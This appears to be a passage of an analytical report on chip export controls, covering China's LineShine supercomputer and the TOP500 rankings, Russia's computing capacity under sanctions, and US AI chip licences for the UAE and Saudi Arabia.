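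Fear of sanctions is the best-supported reason for Chinese centres not submitting systems to the TOP500, since a ranking makes a centre more visible to the officials who compile the US Entity List. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*, Chinese colleagues told Dongarra that they weren't permitted to submit. At the Hamburg conference where the June 2026 list came out, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide matching Chinese TOP500 entries to institutions on the Entity List.

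In 2021, some of The Next Platform's contacts suspected that China had another motive: it didn't want Frontier to overtake its machines within months. That might explain why the machines missed one list, but not why they stayed off for years or why China's domestic top-100 ranking also omits them. The fastest machine on the 2024 domestic list is unnamed and has 488 petaflops. According to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*, all hundred machines total 1.406 exaflops, little more than Tianhe-3 alone is thought to sustain.

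Dongarra did not share others' doubts about whether the unranked machines existed. He told the South China Morning Post that researchers had published papers about using them (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). The papers are good evidence that the machines work, but their speeds are still estimates because no one submitted a benchmark run for the TOP500 to check.

LineShine's designers risked less by disclosing the machine. The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List since 2021, and if the machine's parts are all Chinese, the United States can't cut off their supply. Dongarra was also told that the project had received no government money, which made its designers think they were free to submit. Lockwood heard that they still had to fight officials for permission. Nobody has named the sponsor, and Lockwood estimates that the machine cost hundreds of millions.

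### How LineShine works

LineShine has no GPUs or other accelerators. Its LX2 processor is a CPU with a matrix unit in each of its 304 cores, which run at 1.55 GHz. Each core performs 128 FP64 operations per cycle:

304 × 1.55 × 10^9 × 128 ≈ 60.3 × 10^12 operations per second

This is 90 percent of an H100's FP64 rate, for about the same power. The HPL run used 45,360 of these processors. The table compares the results with those of El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced. Most of the figures come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

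| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| HPL (EFLOPS) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| Theoretical peak at FP64 (EFLOPS) | 2.736 | 2.821 |
| Share of peak reached on HPL | 80% | 64% |
| Power (MW) | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| Billion operations per second per watt | 52.1 | 60.9 |
| HPCG (petaflops) | 22.0 | 17.4 |
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision (EFLOPS) | 7.92 | 16.7 |

El Capitan has a higher theoretical peak, but LineShine outperforms it by achieving a larger share of its own peak. Lockwood attributes this partly to LineShine's all-CPU design. In a machine with GPUs, data has to move between the CPU's memory and the GPU's, and the arithmetic units can sit idle during the transfer.

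The HPCG result is more impressive than the ranking. LineShine is 24 times as fast as TaihuLight on HPL and 59 times as fast on HPCG, so its designers largely fixed the earlier machine's memory problem. They did this by putting 32 GB of HBM in each processor package, with 256 GB of slower memory outside the package.

The design is a disadvantage at low precision. An LX2 runs only four times as fast at FP16 as at FP64, compared with almost fifteen times for an H100. LineShine therefore came fourth on HPL-MxP, with less than half of El Capitan's score.

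LineShine is also less energy-efficient than El Capitan. Its HPL run drew 42 MW, about 17 percent more than the 36 MW it would have drawn at El Capitan's efficiency. The 42 MW figure comes from the least demanding of the TOP500's three measurement methods and could be slightly off, but a national laboratory can pay for the extra electricity either way.

The network also looks like a compromise. Lockwood reconstructs it from a diagram that the chief designer, Lu Yutong, showed in Hamburg. Only one of its four layers uses optical links, and if every processor sent data across the whole machine at once, each would get about an eighth of its normal bandwidth. Lockwood suggests that the designers meant to save money and limit their use of foreign optical parts. HPL still runs well on such a network, but programs that send more data across the machine could run more slowly.

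Researchers use the machine for scientific work as well as benchmarks. They used it for 14 papers submitted for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards scientific applications on supercomputers. Lockwood also met a non-Chinese researcher who was already using it productively.

### Who made the chips and memory?

Dongarra's report says the LX2's manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated". The designer is also unconfirmed, but Peddie's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* attributes the chip to Huawei. The software supports this attribution because it includes Huawei's mathematics and communication libraries. Published papers on the machine leave out the generation of both kinds of memory, an omission Lockwood considers deliberate.

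Official statements don't establish where the chips were made. Liu reports in *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking* that Lu said the CPUs and HBM were domestically developed. Shenzhen Government Online describes "a fully domestically developed hardware and software stack". But a Chinese company can develop a chip and have it made in Taiwan, as Huawei did for years. The software claim is wrong as stated, because the HPL run used OpenBLAS and OpenMPI, two international open-source packages.

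What LineShine shows about the controls depends on the missing details.

| Logic dies | HBM | What LineShine would show |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Chinese | China can make every main part of a leading scientific machine, at least in tens of thousands |
| SMIC | Foreign | China can make the processors but still needed memory that the controls now restrict |
| TSMC or another foreign foundry | Either | The controls leaked; the machine shows little about Chinese plants |

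Tom's Hardware infers that SMIC made the LX2 because TSMC is closed to such a customer. Export controls should bar TSMC from making it, both under the supercomputer rule and because the chip's listed 8-bit rate of 960 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of 960 × 8 = 7,680, above the limit of 4,800. But Huawei obtained nearly three million TSMC dies through Sophgo, which the same reasoning would have ruled out.

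LineShine's efficiency doesn't show who made its chips either. Frontier's accelerators use TSMC's N6 process, whose density SMIC has matched with N+3, and Frontier performs 55 billion operations per second per watt. A process like SMIC's could therefore achieve LineShine's 52 billion. SMIC is still the most likely manufacturer, because the supercomputer rule was already in force when the hardware project began in 2023, and it would have been reckless to design the chips around a foundry that could cut off supply.

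There is a hint that the memory is Chinese. Each processor has eight stacks of only 4 GB each, with a combined bandwidth of about 4 TB/s. Lockwood infers from the speed that they are HBM2e, an older generation that CXMT may have begun shipping in 2025, the year LineShine was installed. Foreign makers mostly sold HBM2e in stacks of 8 or 16 GB. A smaller stack probably has fewer or smaller dies and is easier to make, so it would suit a manufacturer still learning to produce it.

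### Does LineShine show that the controls failed?

Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that China hopes to convince the world that "export controls are useless by hoping we ignore the details". The most important detail is how little of China's computing capacity LineShine represents. Dongarra puts its theoretical peak at about 11 EFLOPS at FP16, the precision of China's official AI total, which was 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026:

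11 ÷ 2,185 ≈ 0.5 percent

That is about 11,000 H100s. At the rate the official total grew in the second quarter of 2026, China adds that much capacity every three or four days.

LineShine needed very few chips. Its 45,360 processors contain about 91,000 compute dies. Their size is unpublished, but if they were as large as the dies in Huawei's 910C and only 18 percent of them worked, SMIC would have needed:

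91,000 ÷ 14 good dies per wafer = 6,500 wafers

SMIC could have made LineShine's chips in ten days at the lowest estimate of its advanced capacity, 20,000 wafers a month, or in about five weeks if only one die in twenty worked. The machine's 1.45 million GB of HBM would equip about 11,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, while Huawei plans to produce hundreds of thousands of AI chips with HBM in 2026. A plant could therefore supply LineShine and still have far too little capacity to supply the AI industry.

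Goodrich also said that LineShine wouldn't be in the top five if the large cloud companies entered their systems. This is plausible even at FP64. Microsoft's Eagle, which is on the list, reached 561 petaflops with 14,400 H100s, or 39 trillion operations a second for each chip:

2,198 × 10^15 ÷ (39 × 10^12) ≈ 56,000 H100s

Several American companies have more H100s than that, though not always in one connected machine. Their newest clusters may score lower in the ranking, because 100,000 B300s would have a theoretical FP64 peak of only 0.12 EFLOPS. LineShine leads partly because the companies with the most money no longer want high FP64 performance, which is what the ranking measures.

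The argument about volume holds against the claim that controls on AI chips have failed, but not against the claim about supercomputers. The United States blacklisted Chinese supercomputing centres mainly over weapons research, and a weapons laboratory needs one or two good machines, not millions of chips. LineShine is strong evidence that the controls failed to deny China the computing capability such research needs, and it would be even if TSMC had secretly made the processors. LineShine is a civilian machine, open to foreign scientists, but a military laboratory could presumably order the same parts.

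The controls may still have delayed or shrunk China's best machines. China's top speed rose about fourteenfold from TaihuLight in 2016 to Tianhe-3 in 2021, but only 1.7-fold from Tianhe-3 to LineShine. The American record also rose just 1.6-fold from Frontier's first result to El Capitan's. Because progress at FP64 slowed in both countries, the 2021 and 2022 restrictions are not needed to explain the Chinese slowdown. China may also have faster machines that it hasn't disclosed.

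Lin expects the American side to speed up. In Hamburg he argued that losing first place would alarm Washington and bring more money to the US Department of Energy's laboratories.

### Why counts of TOP500 systems mislead

News reports often use the number of systems on the list to compare countries. By that measure Chinese supercomputing has collapsed.

| List | Chinese systems | American systems |
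|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 202 | 143 |
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 |
| November 2022 | 162 | 126 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The last row comes from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), which reports that China's 18 systems placed it seventh. But while the number of Chinese systems on the list fell by more than half from the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, the official figure for China's total computing capacity rose from 180 to 280 EFLOPS.

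A country's count on the TOP500 list can fall even if it switches nothing off, because the minimum performance rises and older systems drop out. The count shrinks if their owners submit nothing new. The slowest machine on the list needed 2.66 petaflops in June 2026 and 2.86 in November, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* (Hsiao) links the decline after June 2023 to the blacklisting of Inspur, a large server maker, that March. Inspur may have had trouble getting chips, but it also had a new reason not to disclose its systems, and the count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

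The earlier Chinese lead was just as doubtful. ServeTheHome reported that Lenovo ran HPL on parts of commercial clusters simply to get more systems onto the TOP500 list. An internet company's web servers could count as several supercomputers if someone benchmarked them in parts.

Counting systems also gives the fastest machine the same weight as the 500th. China has 3.6 percent of the systems on the November 2026 list, but LineShine alone provides 11 percent of the list's combined 19.57 EFLOPS. If countries were ranked by combined speed, this one submission would move China well up from seventh place, and China could have moved up years earlier by submitting OceanLight.

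The new list contains another sign that some Chinese operators are returning. China Telecom, a state-owned company, entered a cloud system with Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators. A system with Hygon chips had last entered the ranking in November 2018, before the US government blacklisted the company. If more operators follow, China's count will rise even if the country has no more chips than before.

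Most of the world's computing capacity is missing from the Top500 list. All 500 systems together match the performance of about half a million H100s running at the per-chip rate Eagle achieves. Most of the big cloud companies don't compete for a place on the list. Five American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

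## Russia and the Gulf states under chip export controls

China has its own chip designers and plants, and companies rich enough to rent computing capacity abroad, so it is hard to tell which of these has protected it from the controls. Russia and the Gulf states each lack some of these advantages. Russia makes almost no advanced chips and has had no legal way to import them since 2022. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia make none, but they have money, and Washington has been willing to license sales to them.

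### What Russia lost in 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States began requiring licences for nearly all semiconductors, computers and telecoms equipment going to Russia, and it refused most applications. A foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to foreign-made goods. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar measures. Intel, AMD and Nvidia stopped all sales to Russia within weeks of the invasion. The controls imposed on China in October 2022 were much narrower, and Chinese companies could still buy ordinary servers and cut-down AI chips.

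Russia also lost access to TSMC, the foundry that had made processors for the two best-known Russian designers, MCST (which designs the Elbrus line) and Baikal Electronics. Their newer designs needed 28- or 16-nanometre processes, but Russian plants could produce chips in volume only at about 90 nanometres.

Losing access to a foundry did little direct damage to Russia's computing capacity, because the fastest Russian machines used Nvidia accelerators rather than Russian processors. An Elbrus-16C, MCST's most advanced design, performs about 0.75 trillion FP64 operations a second, so it would take about 90 of them to match one H100. But without a foundry, Russia can't replace foreign processors with its own, as China did with Intel's after 2015.

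### The target of 1 EFLOPS by 2030

Russia's first national AI strategy set only qualitative goals, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). President Putin revised the strategy on 15 February 2024. The new text, quoted by TASS, attributes some of the difficulties since 2022 to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries". It also sets a target of raising the combined capacity of Russian supercomputers from 0.073 EFLOPS in 2022 to 1 EFLOPS in 2030. Later that month Putin called for a tenfold increase by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian government to issue grants enabling companies and researchers to rent supercomputers*.

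The baseline suggests how officials measured capacity. Seven Russian machines were on the TOP500 list in November 2022, and their scores in petaflops add up to almost the same number:

21.5 + 16.0 + 12.8 + 12.0 + 6.7 + 2.5 + 2.3 ≈ 74 petaflops, or 0.074 EFLOPS

Officials probably calculated the baseline by adding up the performance of the machines on the list. If so, the target is in measured FP64 performance, and the baseline leaves out unlisted machines. Microsoft's Eagle performs 39 trillion operations a second per H100. At that rate, 1 EFLOPS would take about 26,000 H100s, compared with about 1,000 at peak FP16 rates. A change of precision like the one in China's official series could therefore meet the Russian target with almost no new hardware.

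If Russia's target refers to FP64 performance, the country's computing capacity needs to grow 39 percent a year for eight years, slightly slower than China's plan requires. The amounts of computing capacity involved are tiny by comparison, since China adds the equivalent of 26,000 H100s in about a week.

Russian planners once considered a larger build-out. In late 2023 Digital Economy, a quasi-governmental organisation, said Russia could build ten supercomputers with 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs by 2030, using the H100 as its reference, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia sets hopes on supercomputers*. It is unclear whether that GPU count is for each machine or for all ten. If it is for all ten, the upper figure would give a combined theoretical FP64 peak of almost exactly 1 EFLOPS, which may be where the official target came from.

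An official total for 2024 or 2025 would show whether Russia is on course, but the recent announcements are mostly about administration. A government roadmap from March 2026 covers common requirements for shared supercomputer centres, rules for access to them and a research network connecting universities (www1.ru, 2026). Better access helps scientists use existing machines but doesn't add capacity.

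### Fewer machines, or fewer reported?

Russian supercomputing stopped growing in 2021, as measured by the TOP500 list. Russia had seven machines on the list at the end of that year, including three new systems from the internet company Yandex, and had added no others by the end of 2024. The two slowest fall short of the 2.86 petaflops needed for a place on the November 2026 list, so Russia's count has fallen to five unless someone has submitted a new system.

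Russian supercomputer owners now have an even stronger reason than Chinese owners to keep their machines off the TOP500 list. Any powerful new Russian machine would almost certainly contain illegally exported chips, and each entry includes the processor's name.

HSE University in Moscow reports that its cHARISMa machine ranks tenth on Russia's domestic Top 50 list, after an upgrade in December 2025 raised its peak from 2.2 to 3.5 petaflops. About 52 H100s, or seven ordinary AI servers, have the same FP64 peak. Either very few Russian organisations own that much hardware, or the list omits most of those that do.

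Customs records point to the second explanation. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had sent 1,111 of Dell's top AI servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. That is $270,000 each, a plausible price for a server with eight H100s. At Eagle's rate:

1,111 × 8 ≈ 8,900 chips

8,900 × 39 trillion ≈ 0.35 EFLOPS

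In five months, a single trader may have sent Russia servers with nearly five times the capacity of all the country's listed supercomputers in 2022. The records don't show where the servers went after Russian trading companies bought them, and some may have held weaker chips. They may also be spread among many owners, in which case no single machine would rank high. Even so, a fifth of them running would provide about as much capacity as all the supercomputers listed in 2022.

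In 2023, Moscow State University announced a new machine, MSU-270, with 400 petaflops of AI performance. One hundred H100 chips would be enough to reach that figure at their FP8 rate with sparsity. The machine is a sign that some Russian institutions kept getting small numbers of modern accelerators.

Russian users are short of computing power. Tom's Hardware describes the leading Russian machines as already full, and HSE University expects demand to keep growing faster than its upgrades. Chinese companies also complain of shortages while their capacity more than doubles each year, so shortages don't prove that Russia's capacity has stagnated. Russia's total has most likely grown severalfold since 2022 from a very low base, with nearly all of the growth in machines that don't appear on the lists. This estimate relies heavily on one set of shipments.

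Russia also started from a low base that sanctions did not cause. In November 2022 it had about 1.5 percent of the TOP500's combined speed, from machines bought before the war. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) lists shortages of investment and personnel as well as equipment. Russia would probably have been a minor computing power in 2026 even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

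### Licences for the Gulf

A US rule from October 2023 required licences to export advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials worried about the UAE's close ties to China. The table lists the main approvals since then in H100 equivalents (H100e), counting an A100 as 0.32 and a GB300, Nvidia's best chip in late 2025, as 2.5.

| Date | Recipient | Chips approved | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
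| 2024 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| October 2025 | Oracle and other American customers, in the UAE | Several billion dollars' worth | – |
| 19 November 2025 | G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
| 19 November 2025 | Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
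| 10 July 2026 | UAE government, G42 and eight American companies | Any number, without a licence | – |

Microsoft published its own figures, and ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* dates the company's earlier licences to 2024. The licence for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s covered GB300s, each worth about eight A100s, so Microsoft could send about 7,500 chips. The November approvals come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two of these processors, and if the department was counting modules, the last two H100e figures double.

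Until the autumn of 2025, American policy kept the Gulf's supply very small. Microsoft was one of the few companies with licences for the UAE, and under the Biden administration it accumulated the equivalent of about 6,800 H100s there. Each of the two November approvals allowed thirteen times that amount.

### The five-month delay

In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. Its first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a project of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. Nearly five months later the chip deal was still stalled, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *Delays to Trump's UAE chips deal frustrate Nvidia's Jensen Huang, officials* (Tanna, 2025).

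The chips were delayed because the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted the UAE to finalise its investments in the United States before any were shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported the first licences on 10 October, and Arabian Business adds that they followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a matching amount. G42 waited until November for its licence. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first delivery in May 2026, a year after the deal, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE Advances AI Ambitions with First Nvidia Chip Shipment* (2026).

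The delay probably didn't hold up the campus. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that builders finished the two buildings for its first 200 megawatts only in December 2026, seven months after the first chips arrived. The site is now being commissioned, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, so it may slightly miss its planned 2026 opening.

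The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* gives a TrendForce estimate that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. If all the power goes to such servers:

200,000 kW ÷ 140 kW × 72 ≈ 103,000 chips, or about 257,000 H100e

That capacity, in two buildings, is about a tenth of China's official total. G42's approval for 35,000 chips would fill only a third of it. The remaining 68,000 chips would cost about $3.4 billion at an assumed $50,000 each, which the American customers' "several billion" could cover. The approvals of late 2025 were therefore roughly large enough to fill the space that was ready a year later.

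The stronger argument that licensing slowed the UAE concerns the period before the deal. Companies don't build a gigawatt of data centres for chips they can't import, and the partners broke ground only after the US government had agreed in principle. Licensing could have delayed this project by at most nineteen months, the time between the October 2023 rule and the May 2025 deal. The actual delay was probably shorter, because few companies anywhere were planning sites of that size in 2023.

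### The terms of access

Licensing had a clearer effect on who owns the chips and who may use them. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which announced the licence-free list in July, noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments.

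Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that anyone in the UAE who is not on that list still needs a licence, as does anyone who wants to supply a Chinese-owned company there. The approvals for G42 and its subsidiary Core42 lapse on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies. The eight companies with no such deadline, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are already American.

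A national total of computing capacity counts chips regardless of who controls them. It includes, for example, the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Emirati ministries and companies will use the chips in Abu Dhabi, but American companies own many of them, and the US government can refuse the next shipment.

### Saudi Arabia, where money may be the limit

Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Humain planned to open data centers in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 megawatts of capacity. Humain's chief executive told Bloomberg that the first 18,000 chips depended on American approval, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). The United States approved nearly twice as many chips that November.

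Humain has been slow to deploy chips. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 GPUs and 84 megawatts, starting at the end of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027. Humain already runs a cluster of recent Nvidia chips for the Saudi commerce ministry, but Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* calls it a small fraction of what the company has committed to build. Humain has committed to up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, some of them in the United States.

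Humain plans for 27,000 chips under a licence for 35,000, which suggests that something other than the licence is holding it back. The headline of Hancock (2026), *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*, suggests that the constraint is money, since the kingdom is reining in its spending. But if the 27,000 chips are in addition to the original 18,000, the total of 45,000 exceeds the licence and Humain will need a new one. Saudi Arabia didn't get the exemptions that the UAE received in July, so US export controls could still become the main constraint in 2027.

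War now also limits the growth of computing capacity in the Gulf. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources expect the Emirati authorities to spread the rest of the 5 gigawatts over several sites, some of them underground, though G42 says work is going as planned. Electricity could also run short. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus would use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power demand.

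### Production, money and licences

| | China | Russia | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic AI chips | Hundreds of thousands of H100e a year | Almost none | None |
| Money | Plenty, but far less than American companies | Scarce | Plenty in the UAE, tighter in Saudi Arabia |
| American licences | A few chip types, which Beijing also limits | None | Broad for the UAE, case by case for Saudi Arabia |
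| Other supply | Smuggling and foreign rentals | Traders in third countries | Little need for any |

Russia's experience is hard to reconcile with the theory that export controls push a country towards self-sufficiency. The United States cut Russia off earlier and far more completely than it did China, which gave Russian chip designers a captive market. But they had no plant that could make their chips, while Chinese designers could use SMIC, a domestic foundry.

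Chips that evade export controls matter more to a country with little computing capacity. The 8,900 chips in the Indian shipments may have greatly increased Russia's capacity, but they would raise the capacity inside China by only half a percent, too little for any estimate to detect.

The UAE shows how fast capacity can grow when a government has money and US approval. In about two years, it went from licenses for the equivalent of 6,800 H100s to buildings for a quarter of a million. China could also afford to grow this fast, but it wouldn't accept the UAE's terms, which require American ownership of much of the hardware and end the approval in April unless the UAE's leading AI company becomes American.
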